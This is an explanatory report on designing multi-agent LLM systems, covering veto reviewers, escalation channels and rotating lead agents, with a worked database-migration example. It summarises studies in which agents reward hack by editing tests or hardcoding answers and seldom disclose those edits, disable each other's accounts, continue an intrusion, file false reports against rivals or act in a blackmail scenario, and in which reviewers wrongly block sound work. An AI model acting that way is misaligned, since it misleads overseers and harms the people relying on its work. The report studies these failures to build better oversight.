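Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Precise but Uncoupled* that how often a reviewer's criticism is correct can be a poor guide to whether a system solves more problems. They compared two designs on 4,181 competition mathematics problems, using the same model in every role. In the pipeline, a planner breaks the problem down, an executor answers it, and a reviewer either passes the answer on for marking or returns it. In the group design, three equal agents discuss a shared answer and can submit it only if all three approve.

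When the pipeline's reviewer warned of an error, it was right 86.1% of the time, compared with 64.4% in the group, but the group solved more problems. Useful criticism changed the next answer only 33.6% of the time in the pipeline, compared with 93.5% in the group. The rate of repairs guided by a reviewer was 5.1% in the pipeline and 28.6% in the group. In one pipeline run, the reviewer supplied a corrected answer, but the system submitted the old one.

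Asking the executor to acknowledge each criticism made matters worse. Useful criticism then changed the answer only 17.5% of the time, and the pipeline's accuracy fell from 85.2% to 82.5%. The executor could satisfy the request by writing an acknowledgment without changing its answer. A lead told to "address the reviewer's comments" could do the same, so the program should demand a plan that passes the failed test. Placing the reviewer's advice directly in the executor's working context worked better, but the resulting accuracy of 86.3% was still below the group's accuracy.

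The executor's resistance to criticism also protected correct answers. When the reviewer wrongly criticized a correct answer, the pipeline kept the answer 92% of the time, compared with only 71% for the group. Any rule that makes correct criticism harder to ignore will probably make mistaken criticism harder to ignore too.

The comparison can't isolate the effect of the approval rule, because the two designs also differ in how agents share information and discuss answers. Yang and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with a different model, Gemma 3, and found the same gap in uptake but a different overall ranking. In both designs, agents review answers to mathematics problems, not plans that other agents will carry out. The safest lesson is that designers should measure how often correct criticism changes the plan rather than assume that a precise reviewer is effective.

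### Choosing the reviewer

The choice of reviewer matters a great deal once a rejection is binding. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, gave three reviewers the same 100 solutions that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had written for olympiad mathematics problems. The reviewers were Gemini itself; gpt-oss-20b, a mid-tier model from another family; and Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model that could solve almost none of the problems. If a reviewer rejected a solution, Gemini revised it once using the criticism.

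| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected (of 48) | Correct answers rejected (of 52) | Answers repaired | Answers spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | – | – | – | – | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41 | 18 | 9 | 3 | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 | 1 | 12 | 0 | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 52% |

Gemini found the most errors in its own work but also rejected a third of its correct answers. This did little damage only because it kept its answer after 15 of the 18 false rejections. The three answers it changed all became wrong. If a veto had forced it to change all 18, final accuracy would have been 43%, other things being equal. A reviewer that does little damage while it is advisory can therefore do serious damage once it can block.

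The mid-tier reviewer raised accuracy by 12 percentage points without making any correct answer wrong, but it increased average token use from 668 to 3,511 per problem. The weakest reviewer changed none of the 100 answers and still doubled token use, to 1,353. It approved answers almost automatically, so its approval could give a lead false confidence.

The improvement from 52% to 64% is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between 64% and Gemini's 58% could be. The experiment also used only one model of each kind, so it can't separate the benefit of another model family from that of a better reviewer. A capable model from another family is still the best first choice to hold a veto over the lead's plan, and a planted-error test can check whether it is good enough for the role.

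Even the mid-tier reviewer's correct rejections often failed to produce a correct answer. Of the 27 wrong answers it rejected, 12 became right after revision, 12 became wrong in a new way, and three stayed the same. The program in this experiment accepted the revisions without another review, which a real veto would require.

The experiment's program treated an empty or unreadable review as approval, as it did for 16% of the mid-tier reviewer's responses. In a real veto, this would be a serious flaw. For a step that deletes or overwrites data, the program should treat such a review as a rejection and ask for another.

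### Blocking without repairing

In Tanveer's experiment, every rejection led to a revision. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, measured what happens when a reviewer can only reject the result. Agents handled simulated requests to an online shop, such as refunds and exchanges. After each conversation, a verifier accepted or rejected the agent's claim that it had finished.

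Of 229 outcomes, 137 were wrong and 92 were correct. The verifier rejected 83 of the wrong outcomes (61%) and 16 of the correct ones (17%), the rates behind the earlier voting example. That left 54 wrong and 76 correct outcomes that it had not rejected. The share that were wrong therefore fell from

$$\frac{137}{229} = 60\% \qquad\text{to}\qquad \frac{54}{54+76} = 42\%.$$

The agent had never claimed to have finished in six of the remaining 54 cases, so 48 wrong outcomes passed as complete. Without the verifier, 131 would have passed.

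But the verifier didn't correct any wrong outcomes. After the check, the shop could use only 76 of its 92 correct outcomes, and somebody still had to deal with the 99 rejected cases. The check also came after the agent had acted, so it couldn't reverse a refund paid to the wrong account. In the migration, vetoing the finished database wouldn't bring back the old one if the company had already deleted it.

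The verifier used the same model as the agent it was checking, read at most the last eight messages, each cut to 300 characters, and could not open the shop's database. A reviewer with access to the database would probably do better. On a small set of airline tasks, the verifier again rejected 61% of wrong outcomes, but it also rejected seven of 17 correct ones, so the false-rejection rate from the shop tasks may not carry over to a new kind of task.

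As with workers' objections, false alarms dominate when most of the work is sound. If only 5% of outcomes were wrong, roughly 85% of this verifier's rejections would be mistaken.

### When a veto pays

A veto pays when the loss it prevents is greater than the damage from false rejections plus the cost of the review:

$$p\,d\,r\,L > (1-p)\,f\,D + c.$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the plan is wrong, $d$ the chance that the reviewer detects the fault, $r$ the chance that the rejection leads to a successful repair, and $L$ the loss avoided. The false-rejection rate is $f$, the average damage from a false rejection is $D$, and the cost of one review is $c$.

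In a hypothetical migration, 5% of plans are wrong, and the reviewer detects 60% of the faulty ones and rejects 17% of the sound ones. Half of the detected faults end in a good repair. Untangling the merged customer records would cost \$20,000, a false rejection wastes \$200 of an engineer's time, and each review costs \$2. The expected benefit is

$$0.05 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 \times 20{,}000 = \$300,$$

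while the expected cost is

$$0.95 \times 0.17 \times 200 + 2 = \$34.30.$$

The veto is clearly worthwhile.

Suppose the same reviewer checks a weekly sales summary, where an error costs \$50, a false rejection \$10 and a review 10 cents. The veto's benefit is \$0.75 and its cost about \$1.72, so the team would be better off without it. The veto would break even only if the false-rejection rate fell to about 7%.

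The migration result is less secure than it looks, because a false rejection can waste time and also lead the orchestrator to change a sound plan into a faulty one. In Tanveer's experiment, this happened in three of the 18 false rejections in Gemini's review of its own work. If one false rejection in six caused a \$20,000 failure, $D$ would rise from \$200 to about \$3,533. The expected cost would then be \$573, and the veto would do more harm than good. With a false-rejection rate of 2%, close to the mid-tier reviewer's one in 52, the cost would be \$69.

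Reducing false rejections can therefore be more valuable than catching a few more errors. It also helps if a rejection doesn't automatically require a revision. The lead should be able to respond with its own evidence, for example by showing that the supposed duplicates are test accounts, and the program should then reopen the review.

$r$ depends on when the reviewer intervenes. If the old database still works, stopping the migration protects the customer records even if nobody repairs the plan, so $r$ is effectively 1 for that part of the loss. If the refund has already gone out, rejecting the result recovers nothing, so $r$ is 0 however accurate the reviewer is.

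Zhang and colleagues also calculate a break-even loss and put the verifier's cost at less than one cent per case. Their formula adds the value of correct outcomes and avoided errors, then subtracts the cost of computation. However, it counts a correct outcome as a success even when the verifier has withheld it, so it omits the damage from false rejections. In the migration, that damage was by far the larger part of the cost.

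A planted-error test can estimate $d$, $r$ and $f$, but not $p$, because the tester chooses how many plans contain an error. To estimate $p$, the designer has to audit a sample of the lead's real plans. If errors are too rare to count reliably, it is better to calculate the error rate below which the veto does more harm than good. With the original figures for the migration, that rate is about one plan in 170.

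### What a reviewer may overturn

A reviewer with good evidence that a database migration will lose customer records should be able to block it, but it is much less clear that a reviewer should be able to block a migration over a column name. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (Ali, 2026) compared two kinds of reviewer, one that could replace any decision and one that could act only with proof that a rule had been broken.

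In each task, an agent chose one of seven policies. It was supposed to pick the one with the best overall result among those that stayed within a limit protecting one of the people affected. A second copy of the same model then reviewed the choice. Under broad authority, the reviewer's recommendation replaced the original. Under the evidence gate, it did so only if the reviewer showed that the original broke the limit and the replacement did not. Ordinary code checked this proof against the task data. Ali applied both rules to the same reviews, so any difference in outcome came from the reviewer's authority.

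With each of two small open models, the reviewer with broad authority replaced 85 of 96 correct policies with worse ones. The gate replaced none, which follows from its rule, since nobody can prove a violation that didn't happen. The more informative result is that the gate repaired as many of the policies that did break the limit as the reviewer did.

The gate can't improve a choice that is acceptable but not the best. This hardly mattered on the policy tasks, because the broad reviewers found the best option in only two and six of 96 such cases. But on a second set of tasks, about choosing public projects, they found it in 51% and 88% of such cases, and the gate prevented all of these improvements. Broad authority may therefore be better when most proposals are acceptable but mediocre and the reviewer is good at improving them.

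Ali also tried giving the reviewer an explicit choice to retain, replace or escalate. Qwen3-8B kept all 48 correct policies but also kept 19 of the 48 that broke the limit. Mistral-Small-24B replaced all 48 correct ones. Neither model ever escalated, so changing the reviewer's options is no substitute for limiting its authority in code.

The models were small, the tasks were artificial and had a known best answer, and the first agent could neither assign work nor defend its choice. The direction of the results should still hold wherever a program can check the evidence. Ali suggests gates for things such as budget limits, authorization, and the origin of data. In the migration, the reviewer could block a plan that loses a customer record, attaches an order to the wrong person, or deletes data without a backup. It could comment on column names and the order of harmless steps, but the lead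 would decide.

Ali's gate requires the reviewer to supply a valid repair, which is too strict for a veto on a plan. The reviewer may be able to prove that customers disappear but not know how the company wants to number them, so proof of the fault should be enough to stop the work.

How well a gate works depends on its rule. If the rule says that the number of distinct IDs must stay the same, the reviewer can't use it to block the lead's faulty plan. The reviewer could even have to block a repaired plan that gives each of the 3,000 duplicated customers a new ID. The rule should be about the people and orders the company wants to protect, rather than a number the lead expects to match.

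### How much to review at once

One reason to show the reviewer a long stretch of the plan is that errors can depend on what comes before and after. Han, Yan and Zhang (2026) tested whether this helps in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* by varying how many planned actions a model reviewed in one call. They paired each faulty sequence with a sound one that differed in a single action, so they could measure false rejections as well as detected errors.

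The main reviewer, Llama 3.3 70B, caught 76.5% of errors in a set of shopping tasks when it reviewed one action and 97.0% when it reviewed eight. But its false-rejection rate rose from 41.9% to 93.5%, so it rejected almost everything when reviewing eight actions. The false-rejection figures rest on only 31 sound sequences, but the gap between the detection and false-rejection rates was largest at one or two actions for all six models tested, including recent commercial ones, and in both types of task.

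Many of the false rejections happened because the reviewer lacked information. When a model reviews eight actions before any of them has run, it can't see what the first seven would return. When Han and colleagues supplied those results, false rejections at eight actions fell from 93.5% to 29.0%. Those results don't exist until the actions run, so a designer can let the harmless steps run before the review. In the migration, the query that counts repeated IDs changes no data, so the program can run it and show the reviewer the result alongside the overwrite step.

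Reviewing fewer actions at a time uses more tokens per action, because every call repeats the instructions and background. Han and colleagues estimate about 460 tokens per action when reviewing two at a time and about 220 when reviewing eight. For a five-step plan, the extra token use is negligible.

The errors in this experiment were single wrong actions, whereas a lead's mistaken premise can affect a whole plan. Sometimes one step is still enough to expose the premise. A reviewer that sees the overwrite rule next to two different people with the same ID doesn't need to read about the application's queries. The lead's bad repair is harder to catch because its two steps, adding a company code to the customer key and attaching orders by ID, each look fine alone and cause a fault only when combined. For errors of this kind, the program can run the whole plan on the scratch copy and ask the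 reviewer only whether every order still belongs to the person who placed it.

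## Letting workers report past the lead agent

A veto helps only if the objection reaches the reviewer. In the centralized design, the copying worker reports only to the lead, so the lead decides whether the reviewer gets its warning about the 3,000 repeated IDs. An escalation channel lets the worker send that warning directly to another recipient.

How much a system needs a channel past the lead agent depends on what leads do with the reports they receive. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with RI-Bench, a benchmark in which agents play senior roles in peer review, a court and a parliamentary inquiry.

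### One specific objection against three vague ones

In the peer-review task, an agent playing an area chair read a real submission to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, along with four reviews and the authors' reply, then recommended accepting or rejecting the paper. A second agent, the program chair, read the recommendation and the same documents and made the final decision. A model had written the reviews to specification. Three were generic and argued against the conference's actual decision, while the fourth supported it and cited specific content from the paper. A lead is in a similar position when four workers report no problems and the copying worker reports repeated IDs.

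Across eight models and 118 papers, the final decision followed the generic majority 48% of the time. The rate ranged from 20% for Claude Opus 5 to 71% for Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3. When the prompts also listed the chairs' duties, such as weighing arguments by their evidence instead of counting votes, the overall rate fell to 28%.

The 48% figure overstates the majority's influence, because the models disagreed with the conference in 31% of cases when they saw only the paper, so the generic reviews account for about 17 percentage points. Listing the duties in the prompts removed this excess. But in a control condition, where three specific reviews supported the conference's decision and one generic review opposed it, listing the duties also reduced agreement with the majority from 99% to 91%. A prompt that makes a lead more likely to overrule a poor majority may therefore make it more likely to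 overrule a good one.

Agents also followed larger majorities more often. In a smaller test with 30 papers and four models, agents under the plain prompt followed a generic majority of two to one in 28% of cases, three to one in 53%, and four to one, the majority the copying worker faces, in 62%.

Adding a second senior agent hardly changed the outcome. Under the plain prompt, the program chair's decision matched the area chair's recommendation in 933 of 944 cases. When Xie and colleagues told it to override recommendations that merely tallied votes, it still agreed in 891 of 939. The program chair may have deferred to the area chair, or the two may have reached the same view independently, since they apparently ran on the same model. The study can't distinguish these explanations because it has no condition in which the program chair decided without seeing the recommendation. Under either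 explanation, the recipient of an escalation should run on a different model from the lead and record its view of the worker's evidence before reading the lead's account.

### Warnings that pass through the lead

A lead can also weaken an objection while passing it on. In the parliamentary task, an agent wrote an inquiry report from witnesses' written evidence. Two of the witnesses each made a factual claim with two limitations, such as a small sample or a restriction to one region. Under the plain prompt, the reports cited 46% of these claims and omitted both limitations from 47% of those they cited. Only about a quarter of all the claims therefore appeared in a report with at least one limitation.

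That figure is rough. A chair has to leave some evidence out, and three human annotators' estimates of the loss among cited claims in a sample ranged from 14% to 85%. But workers often phrase warnings as limitations. If the lead trims these in the same way, "I copied all the records, but about 3,000 IDs occurred twice" becomes "all records copied", whereas an escalation channel delivers the original sentence.

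Agents did better in the court task. Those playing judges received an accurate case record and a lawyer's argument that misstated one fact about the case's history, and they repeated the misstatement in only 2.9% of rulings. The cases came from the US Supreme Court, so some models may have remembered the facts instead of checking the record. Still, the result is a reason for workers' reports to include something the recipient can check.

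The judges usually stated the correct fact without mentioning that the lawyer had got it wrong. They explicitly corrected the error in 9% of rulings under the plain prompt and in 25% when the prompt listed their duties. Leaving the error unmentioned may be fine in a ruling, but a worker needs to be told whether its objection was right, and so does anyone else relying on the same premise. The program should therefore require an explicit answer to every escalation.

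In RI-Bench, the subordinate material never contradicted a plan the senior agent had written, and the senior agent could not ask subordinates questions. A lead agent whose own plan is contradicted may be less receptive than these agents were, but it could also ask questions to clear up a misunderstanding.

### Setting up the channel

The designer first names a recipient that can act without the lead's consent, such as the reviewer who holds a veto or the person responsible for the database. If the recipient can only forward the report to the lead, the lead is still judging an objection to its own plan. The program should deliver the report unedited and store a copy that no agent can change.

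Workers then need to know when to use the channel. Good triggers describe events that a worker can recognize from its own subtask:

- The data contradicts the brief.
- A step would destroy something that nobody can restore.
- Two instructions conflict.
- The lead has received an objection and proceeded without answering it.

"Report any concerns" is a poor trigger, because it invites complaints about column names.

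An experiment by Anthropic shows why conflicting instructions belong on the list. Three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same software in a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. They soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began disabling each other's accounts and killing each other's processes. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, but most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled. In many of the truces, the agents explained the conflict and asked a person to intervene. No agent could have resolved the conflict by following its own instructions more carefully, so it would have been better to report it to a person early.

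The designer also has to decide whether a worker must raise a concern with the lead first. Under aviation's two-challenge rule, a pilot who challenges a colleague's dangerous action twice without an adequate response takes over the controls. The rule gives the colleague a chance to explain and limits how long the challenger waits. An agent system could copy this by opening the channel after one or two unanswered messages. That works only if the lead can reply in the middle of a task, which the lead in Anthropic's 2025 research system could not do. For a step that overwrites data, it is simpler to let the worker use the channel at once and send the lead a copy.

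A report needs the same parts as a devil's advocate's objection, with the worker's evidence added. In the migration, the copying worker could submit this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The customer ID does not identify a customer, so the overwrite rule in my brief will delete customers. |
| Evidence | About 3,000 IDs occur twice in the old table. I compared 20 pairs, and the names and addresses differed in all 20. The query and the 20 pairs are attached. |
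| Consequence | One customer in each such pair will disappear from the new database. If the orders are linked by ID alone, they may end up under the wrong name. |
| What would settle it | Compare names and addresses for every repeated ID, and ask whether the company ever took over another company's customers. |
| Not checked | I have not seen the orders or the rest of the plan. |
| State of the work | I stopped before the first overwrite. The old table is unchanged. |

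The last two fields are optional, but they show the recipient how far the report reaches and how urgent it is.

### Whether the work should wait

Pausing every time a worker reports something would let a confused worker stop a sound migration. Never pausing would make some reports useless, because the damage would come before the answer. Let $q$ be the chance that the report is right, $L$ the loss that a pause would prevent, and $W$ the cost of waiting. A pause is worthwhile when

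$$qL > W.$$

With the earlier hypothetical loss of \$20,000 and a wait that costs \$100, the program should pause if the report has at least a 0.5% chance of being right. If the dispute is over a label that someone could change later for \$20, the same wait isn't justified even if the report is certain to be right.

The program can apply this without estimating $q$ each time by holding any step that deletes or overwrites data until the recipient answers, and letting everything else continue. In the migration, the first worker could keep defining tables as long as nobody loads data into them yet. The hold also needs a deadline and a default. If nobody answers within an hour, the program should keep the old database in use and call a second person rather than treat silence as permission.

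### Answering the reports

A recipient can receive too many reports even when each worker is careful, because false alarms add up. Suppose that each of five workers independently sends a mistaken report on 2% of sound plans. The chance of at least one mistaken report on a sound plan is

$$1 - 0.98^5 = 9.6\%,$$

nearly five times the rate for a single worker.

An ordinary program can do the first round of sorting. It reruns the attached query and closes the report if the result contradicts the claim. If the result supports the claim, or if no query could settle the question, the report goes to the reviewer or to a person. The program should also group reports on the same premise, so that five workers who notice the repeated IDs produce one case with five pieces of evidence.

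The recipient then accepts the claim, rejects it with a reason, or asks for a specific check. The worker and the lead both receive the answer. Without this step, workers may file objections that change nothing.

The US State Department's Dissent Channel, which dates from 1971, has a similar duty to reply. It lets diplomats send their disagreement with a policy to the department's Policy Planning Staff, outside their own chain of command, but it does not change who makes the decision. In 2016, 51 officials used the channel to call for military strikes against the Syrian government, and the policy did not change. Whether or not the officials were right, the case illustrates that a channel can deliver an objection in full without affecting the decision. A designer who wants a report to be able to stop a dangerous step has to build that into the program.

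### Who gives the worker permission

A worker may be less likely to report past the lead if the lead is its only source of instructions. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, treats a Claude agent that directs others as their operator or user. An operator is normally a business that builds a product on the model, and Claude should treat its messages like those of a "relatively (but not unconditionally) trusted manager or employer". A worker should therefore generally follow a lead's brief even when it gives no reasons.

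Messages from a worker to the lead, by contrast, count as information rather than instructions. The lead can weigh a warning about repeated IDs, but it doesn't have to act on it. This is a sensible default, since otherwise a mistaken or compromised worker could take control of the whole system. But it also means that a worker's objection can't by itself compel the lead to act, or a second Claude agent that receives it through an escalation channel, so the program has to impose the pause.

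Anthropic wants Claude to point out other bugs it notices while fixing one. If Claude disagrees with how someone wants a task done, it can voice its concerns but should then respect that person's wishes. If it declines part of a task, it should say so instead of quietly doing worse work. In the migration, these principles favour a copying worker that reports the duplicates over one that overwrites them without comment or secretly keeps both rows.

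They are less clear about what the worker should do if the lead replies, "Overwrite them anyway." The designer can settle this in advance by including permission to escalate in the standing instructions that the program gives every worker, where the lead can't remove it. The lead's brief then applies only within those instructions. Anthropic acknowledges that training does not always produce the intended behaviour, so the designer still needs to test whether workers use the permission.

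### Do agents use the channel?

The best evidence on this kind of reporting comes from agents working alone. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, gave agents programming problems with faulty tests. Some tests accepted only one of several correct solutions, and others contained wrong data. Agents could reward hack, meaning pass the tests illegitimately, by writing expected answers directly into the program or editing the test files.

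The experiment varied whether agents had a tool for reporting problems to a human reviewer and whether they had a written policy listing forbidden forms of reward hacking. The reporting tool had fields for the type of issue, an assessment of the problem, the approaches tried, and a recommendation. Gomez tested the tool and the policy separately, together, and with neither present, along with a fifth condition that added only a short instruction against reward hacking. In each condition, eight models attempted nine problems five times each, for a total of 360 runs.

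| Condition | Reward hacking | Runs with a report | Problems solved | Cost relative to first row |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Neither tool nor policy | 23.6% | – | 50.6% | 1.00 |
| Short instruction | 16.9% | – | 50.3% | 1.11 |
| Tool only | 15.0% | 16.4% | 53.6% | 1.04 |
| Policy only | 9.7% | – | 53.1% | 1.14 |
| Tool and policy | 5.3% | 26.4% | 52.5% | 0.96 |

The cost figures adjust for differences between models and problems. Separate validators judged whether a solution was correct, because the original tests were unreliable.

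With both the tool and the policy, reward hacking fell by 78%, and six of the eight models stopped doing it entirely. There was no detectable loss in problems solved and no detectable rise in cost. The 95% confidence interval for the change in problems solved runs from a loss of 5.4 percentage points to a gain of 9.2, so a small loss is still possible.

The policy alone produced most of this improvement, reducing reward hacking by 13.9 points. Adding the tool reduced it by a further 4.4 points. The 95% confidence interval for that further reduction would be about 0.6 to 8.3 points if the runs were independent, but the same nine problems recur in every condition, so the true uncertainty is larger. Agents with only the policy were told they should not complete a task that conflicted with it, while agents with both were told they must escalate, so part of the further reduction may come from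 the change in wording.

Gomez also told every agent with the tool that escalating is "always preferable to gaming the tests", so the experiment measures the combined effect of the channel and strong encouragement to use it. A designer can copy the encouragement, and should probably also copy a sentence from the combined condition: "Escalating a task is not considered failing to complete it." For that sentence to be true, the program must not count a paused subtask as a failure when it scores or replaces workers.

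Of the 154 runs in which an agent reported a problem, only two also involved hacking the tests. Gomez concludes that the channel redirects agents from hacking to reporting, but most of the agents that reported might have behaved well anyway. In the combined condition, only about 7% of the runs without a report involved hacking, compared with 23.6% of all runs at baseline, so the instructions evidently affected many agents that never used the tool.

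In a 2025 study that Gomez summarizes, giving ten models an escalation channel in a blackmail scenario cut the rate of harmful actions from 38.73% to 1.21%.

### Noticing without reporting

Across all five conditions, agents expressed some concern about the tests in their reasoning or code comments in 44.3% of runs, but mentioned one in their final answer in only 11.8%, even though they could always have added a sentence there. A free-text box in the lead's report format may therefore do little to help the copying worker.

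Agents also often made repairs without reporting them. They edited a test file in 95 runs across the four main conditions, and in 70 of these they submitted a correct solution. Many of these agents had in effect corrected or worked around a broken test, but only two of the 70 disclosed the edit. A copying worker that keeps both rows without reporting it would likewise leave the false premise in place.

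Reports gave the reviewer information that monitoring alone missed. In the conditions with the tool, a classifier reading the agents' visible reasoning and comments identified the actual fault in 38.2% of runs. Including the agents' reports raised this to 48.3%. When an agent submitted a report, it named the actual fault in 153 of 154 cases.

That accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because every problem in these conditions had a fault. Gomez also ran nine problems with sound tests, but only without the tool. The study therefore has no false-alarm rate for the channel, the figure a designer most needs to estimate how many reports a person will have to read.

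No reporting channel helps if workers do not notice the fault. In one of the nine problems, the fault was in test data that the agents could not see, and almost none of them identified it. Likewise, if someone removes the repeated IDs from the table before the lead gives it to the copying worker, the worker has nothing to report.

### Models that resisted

The two models whose hacking rate never reached zero were both from Google's Gemini family. Gemini 3.5 Flash hacked in 24.4% of runs at baseline, 28.9% with the tool, 31.1% with the policy and 17.8% with both. With 45 runs per condition, these changes could be due to chance. The model never submitted a report when it had both the tool and the policy, so any improvement there didn't come from using the channel.

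Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted reports in 53.3% of runs with both the tool and the policy, more than any other model, but it still hacked in 24.4% of them, down from 55.6% at baseline. In 10 of the 24 runs with a report, it also submitted a correct solution, so it was not simply giving up on hard problems. Gomez writes that some of its reports concerned problems with no known fault, which is hard to reconcile with her other results, in which all nine problems had a fault and all 43 of this model's reports across the two conditions identified it.

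At the other extreme, Kimi K2.7 Code submitted a report in only two of 45 runs in the combined condition and never hacked. The number of reports is therefore a poor measure of whether a channel works, and the number of errors that survive is a better one.

The main statistical limit is that there were only nine problems. The baseline hacking rate ranged from 2.5% on one problem to 77.5% on another, and Gomez estimates that, for comparisons across problems, 360 runs provide about as much information as 27 independent ones. The overall reduction in hacking from baseline to the combined condition remains in an analysis that accounts for this. It is much less certain how well the reduction would carry over to other kinds of fault.

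### From a broken test to a mistaken lead

A broken test is probably easier to report than a mistaken lead. Gomez's agents worked alone, and no agent had assigned the task or would have to admit a mistake. The faulty test also often blocked their progress, which gave them a reason to look for an alternative. In the migration, however, the overwrite rule runs without an error message, and the copying worker finishes its subtask on time. To report the problem, the worker has to notice that a successful operation is wrong, then contradict the agent that requested it.

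The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face suggests that a reporting channel might help when many agents share a false belief. According to Gomez, OpenAI's agents wrongly believed that the program scoring them would check how they had obtained the answer. They continued the intrusion for days after they had an answer they could have submitted. If an agent had reported this belief to a person, that person could have corrected it. OpenAI's review listed difficult tasks "without a safe exit" among the contributing problems. It is unknown whether these agents would have used a reporting tool, since some of their training had rewarded them for probing beyond the limits of their task.

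A planted-error test could measure the channel's effect when the lead is mistaken. The lead would brief the copying worker with the false premise about unique IDs, and the program would randomly vary whether the worker has the channel and whether its instructions encourage reporting. Runs on clean data would supply the missing false-alarm rate. The tester would compare how often an objection reaches anyone and how often the customer records survive. Another condition could let the lead see each report before the recipient does, to test whether workers say less when they know the lead is reading.

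### False reports

A channel that can pause work also lets a faulty or badly motivated agent obstruct others. Gomez cites experiments by Ye and Steinhardt in which misaligned agents filed false reports to eliminate their competitors. Workers normally have no reason to compete, but they might if the program rewards the worker with the best result. An agent could also fabricate evidence or send a report in another worker's name.

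The program can prevent impersonation by attaching the sender's identity itself. Rerunning the attached query will expose much fabricated evidence. If there is no query, the recipient has to judge the source, and models vary in how well they do this. In a test by Anthropic, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the agent that a scout might be unreliable. Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time even at higher rates of lying, while the accuracy of Anthropic's Sonnet models fell to 62%.

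Keeping the pause short and making each report easy to check is safer than making the recipient more suspicious of everything. A false report about repeated IDs would then take one query to check and delay work by a few minutes. A recipient that discounts lone reports would discard the copying worker's correct report, because that worker is also a single source that contradicts all the others.

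## Rotating the lead role

The copying worker can use an escalation channel to send its warning past the lead, but the lead usually keeps running the migration afterwards. Rotation gives the role to an agent that has no plan of its own to defend and may act on an objection the old lead dismissed.

### Three ways to change the lead

With fixed turns, the program passes the lead role to the next agent on a list after each round, whether or not anything has gone wrong. In the migration, one agent might write the plan, a second direct the copying and a third assemble the result. Jo (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, describes Trusted MultiLLMN, a system that rotates the role this way. A different agent proposes an answer in each round, and the others vote for it only if they judge it better than their own. To pass, the proposal needs more than two thirds of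 the votes, weighted by each agent's reputation.

The agents can also elect a lead, as teams of robots that each run on a language model do in *DynaHMRC* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026). Every robot describes its abilities, proposes a division of labour and gives a campaign speech, and then they all vote. After a tie they see the counts and vote again, and if the ties continue, a separate model picks the winner. The leader updates the plan after periodic discussions but keeps the role for the whole task, so a robot that discovers a false premise can tell the leader but can't vote for a new one.

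The third option is to keep the lead until it fails a check. In BlockAgents, another system that Jo describes, agents debate the leader's proposal for a set number of rounds, and a new leader takes over if the proposal has not won a majority by then. For the migration, the check could be the red-team agent's trial run. If the lead's revised plan fails the same trial twice, a new lead could get one attempt before the program calls a person.

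Replacing the lead after a failed check seems best suited to preserving dissent, because a worker's evidence can trigger the replacement and a lead with a sound plan keeps the role. However, this method depends heavily on the check, and a test that only compares the number of distinct IDs would leave the mistaken lead in charge.

### The rotating coordinator

Rotation is an old idea in distributed computing, where several processes on different computers have to agree on a value even though some of them may crash. In 1996, Tushar Chandra and Sam Toueg published an algorithm in which the processes take turns as coordinator. Bartl and Linne (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Multiparty Session Types with Global Escape Loops*, describe a variant with four phases in each round:

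1. Every process sends its current belief to the coordinator.
2. The coordinator waits for at least half of these messages, picks the best belief and sends it to everyone.
3. Each process either receives the proposal, adopts it and replies with an acceptance, or suspects that the coordinator has crashed and replies with a refusal.
4. If at least half of the other processes accept, the coordinator announces the decision and everyone stops. Otherwise, the next process on the list takes over.

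With $n$ processes, process $(r \bmod n) + 1$ coordinates round $r$. In a group of five, process 1 leads round 0 and next leads round 5. A decision needs acceptances from two of the other four processes, which form a majority with the coordinator. A process may wrongly suspect a slow coordinator of having failed, but this does little harm because another coordinator will try again. The algorithm requires at least half of the processes to keep working.

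This works well for crashes, but several of its assumptions fail for language models. Unlike a crashed coordinator, which sends nothing, a mistaken lead sends a fluent and plausible plan. In the third phase, a process accepts the proposal when it arrives, without checking its contents, so the copying worker, like everyone else, would adopt the premise that IDs are unique. An agent version would have to ask each worker to judge the proposal, and the worker might conform. The designer also cannot assume that half of the agents are right, since copies of one model may all share the lead's error.

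The algorithm also has a different aim, which is to make all processes settle on the same value, and any proposed value will do. In Chandra and Toueg's version, the coordinator picks the most recently adopted value among those it receives. Any two majorities overlap, so once a majority has accepted a value, every later coordinator receives it and proposes it again. This stops two processes from reaching different decisions, but preserving dissent requires a later lead to be able to overturn a premise the group has already accepted.

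### What rotation does to bad rounds

Suppose one of five agents is faulty and spoils every round it leads, and a run lasts five rounds. The program can pick one lead at random for the whole run, or give each agent one turn as lead.

| | Fixed lead, chosen at random | One turn each |
|---|---:|---:|
| Runs with no bad round | 80% | 0% |
| Runs with exactly one bad round | 0% | 100% |
| Runs with five bad rounds | 20% | 0% |
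| Expected number of bad rounds | 1 | 1 |

Rotation spreads the bad rounds over more runs without reducing their number. This helps if the good rounds can outweigh a bad one. For example, if each lead produces a separate answer to the same question and the majority wins, rotation gives the right answer every time and a fixed lead gives it 80% of the time. Rotation also helps if damage grows faster than the number of bad rounds. If damage is the square of that number, it averages 5 with a fixed lead and 1 with rotation.

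But if a single bad round is fatal, a fixed lead succeeds in 80% of runs and a rotating lead succeeds in none. The migration is closer to this case, because one round that overwrites customer records may lose them.

Rotation can recover if later leads reopen earlier decisions. Let $q$ be the chance that a later lead fails to find and repair the bad round. The faulty agent is equally likely to have any of the five turns, so the chance that its error survives is

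$$\frac{1 + q + q^2 + q^3 + q^4}{5}.$$

If each successor misses half of the errors it inherits, 39% of runs still end with an error, nearly twice the 20% for a fixed lead. Even if successors caught every error they inherited, the rate would only fall to 20%, because no successor checks the last lead's work.

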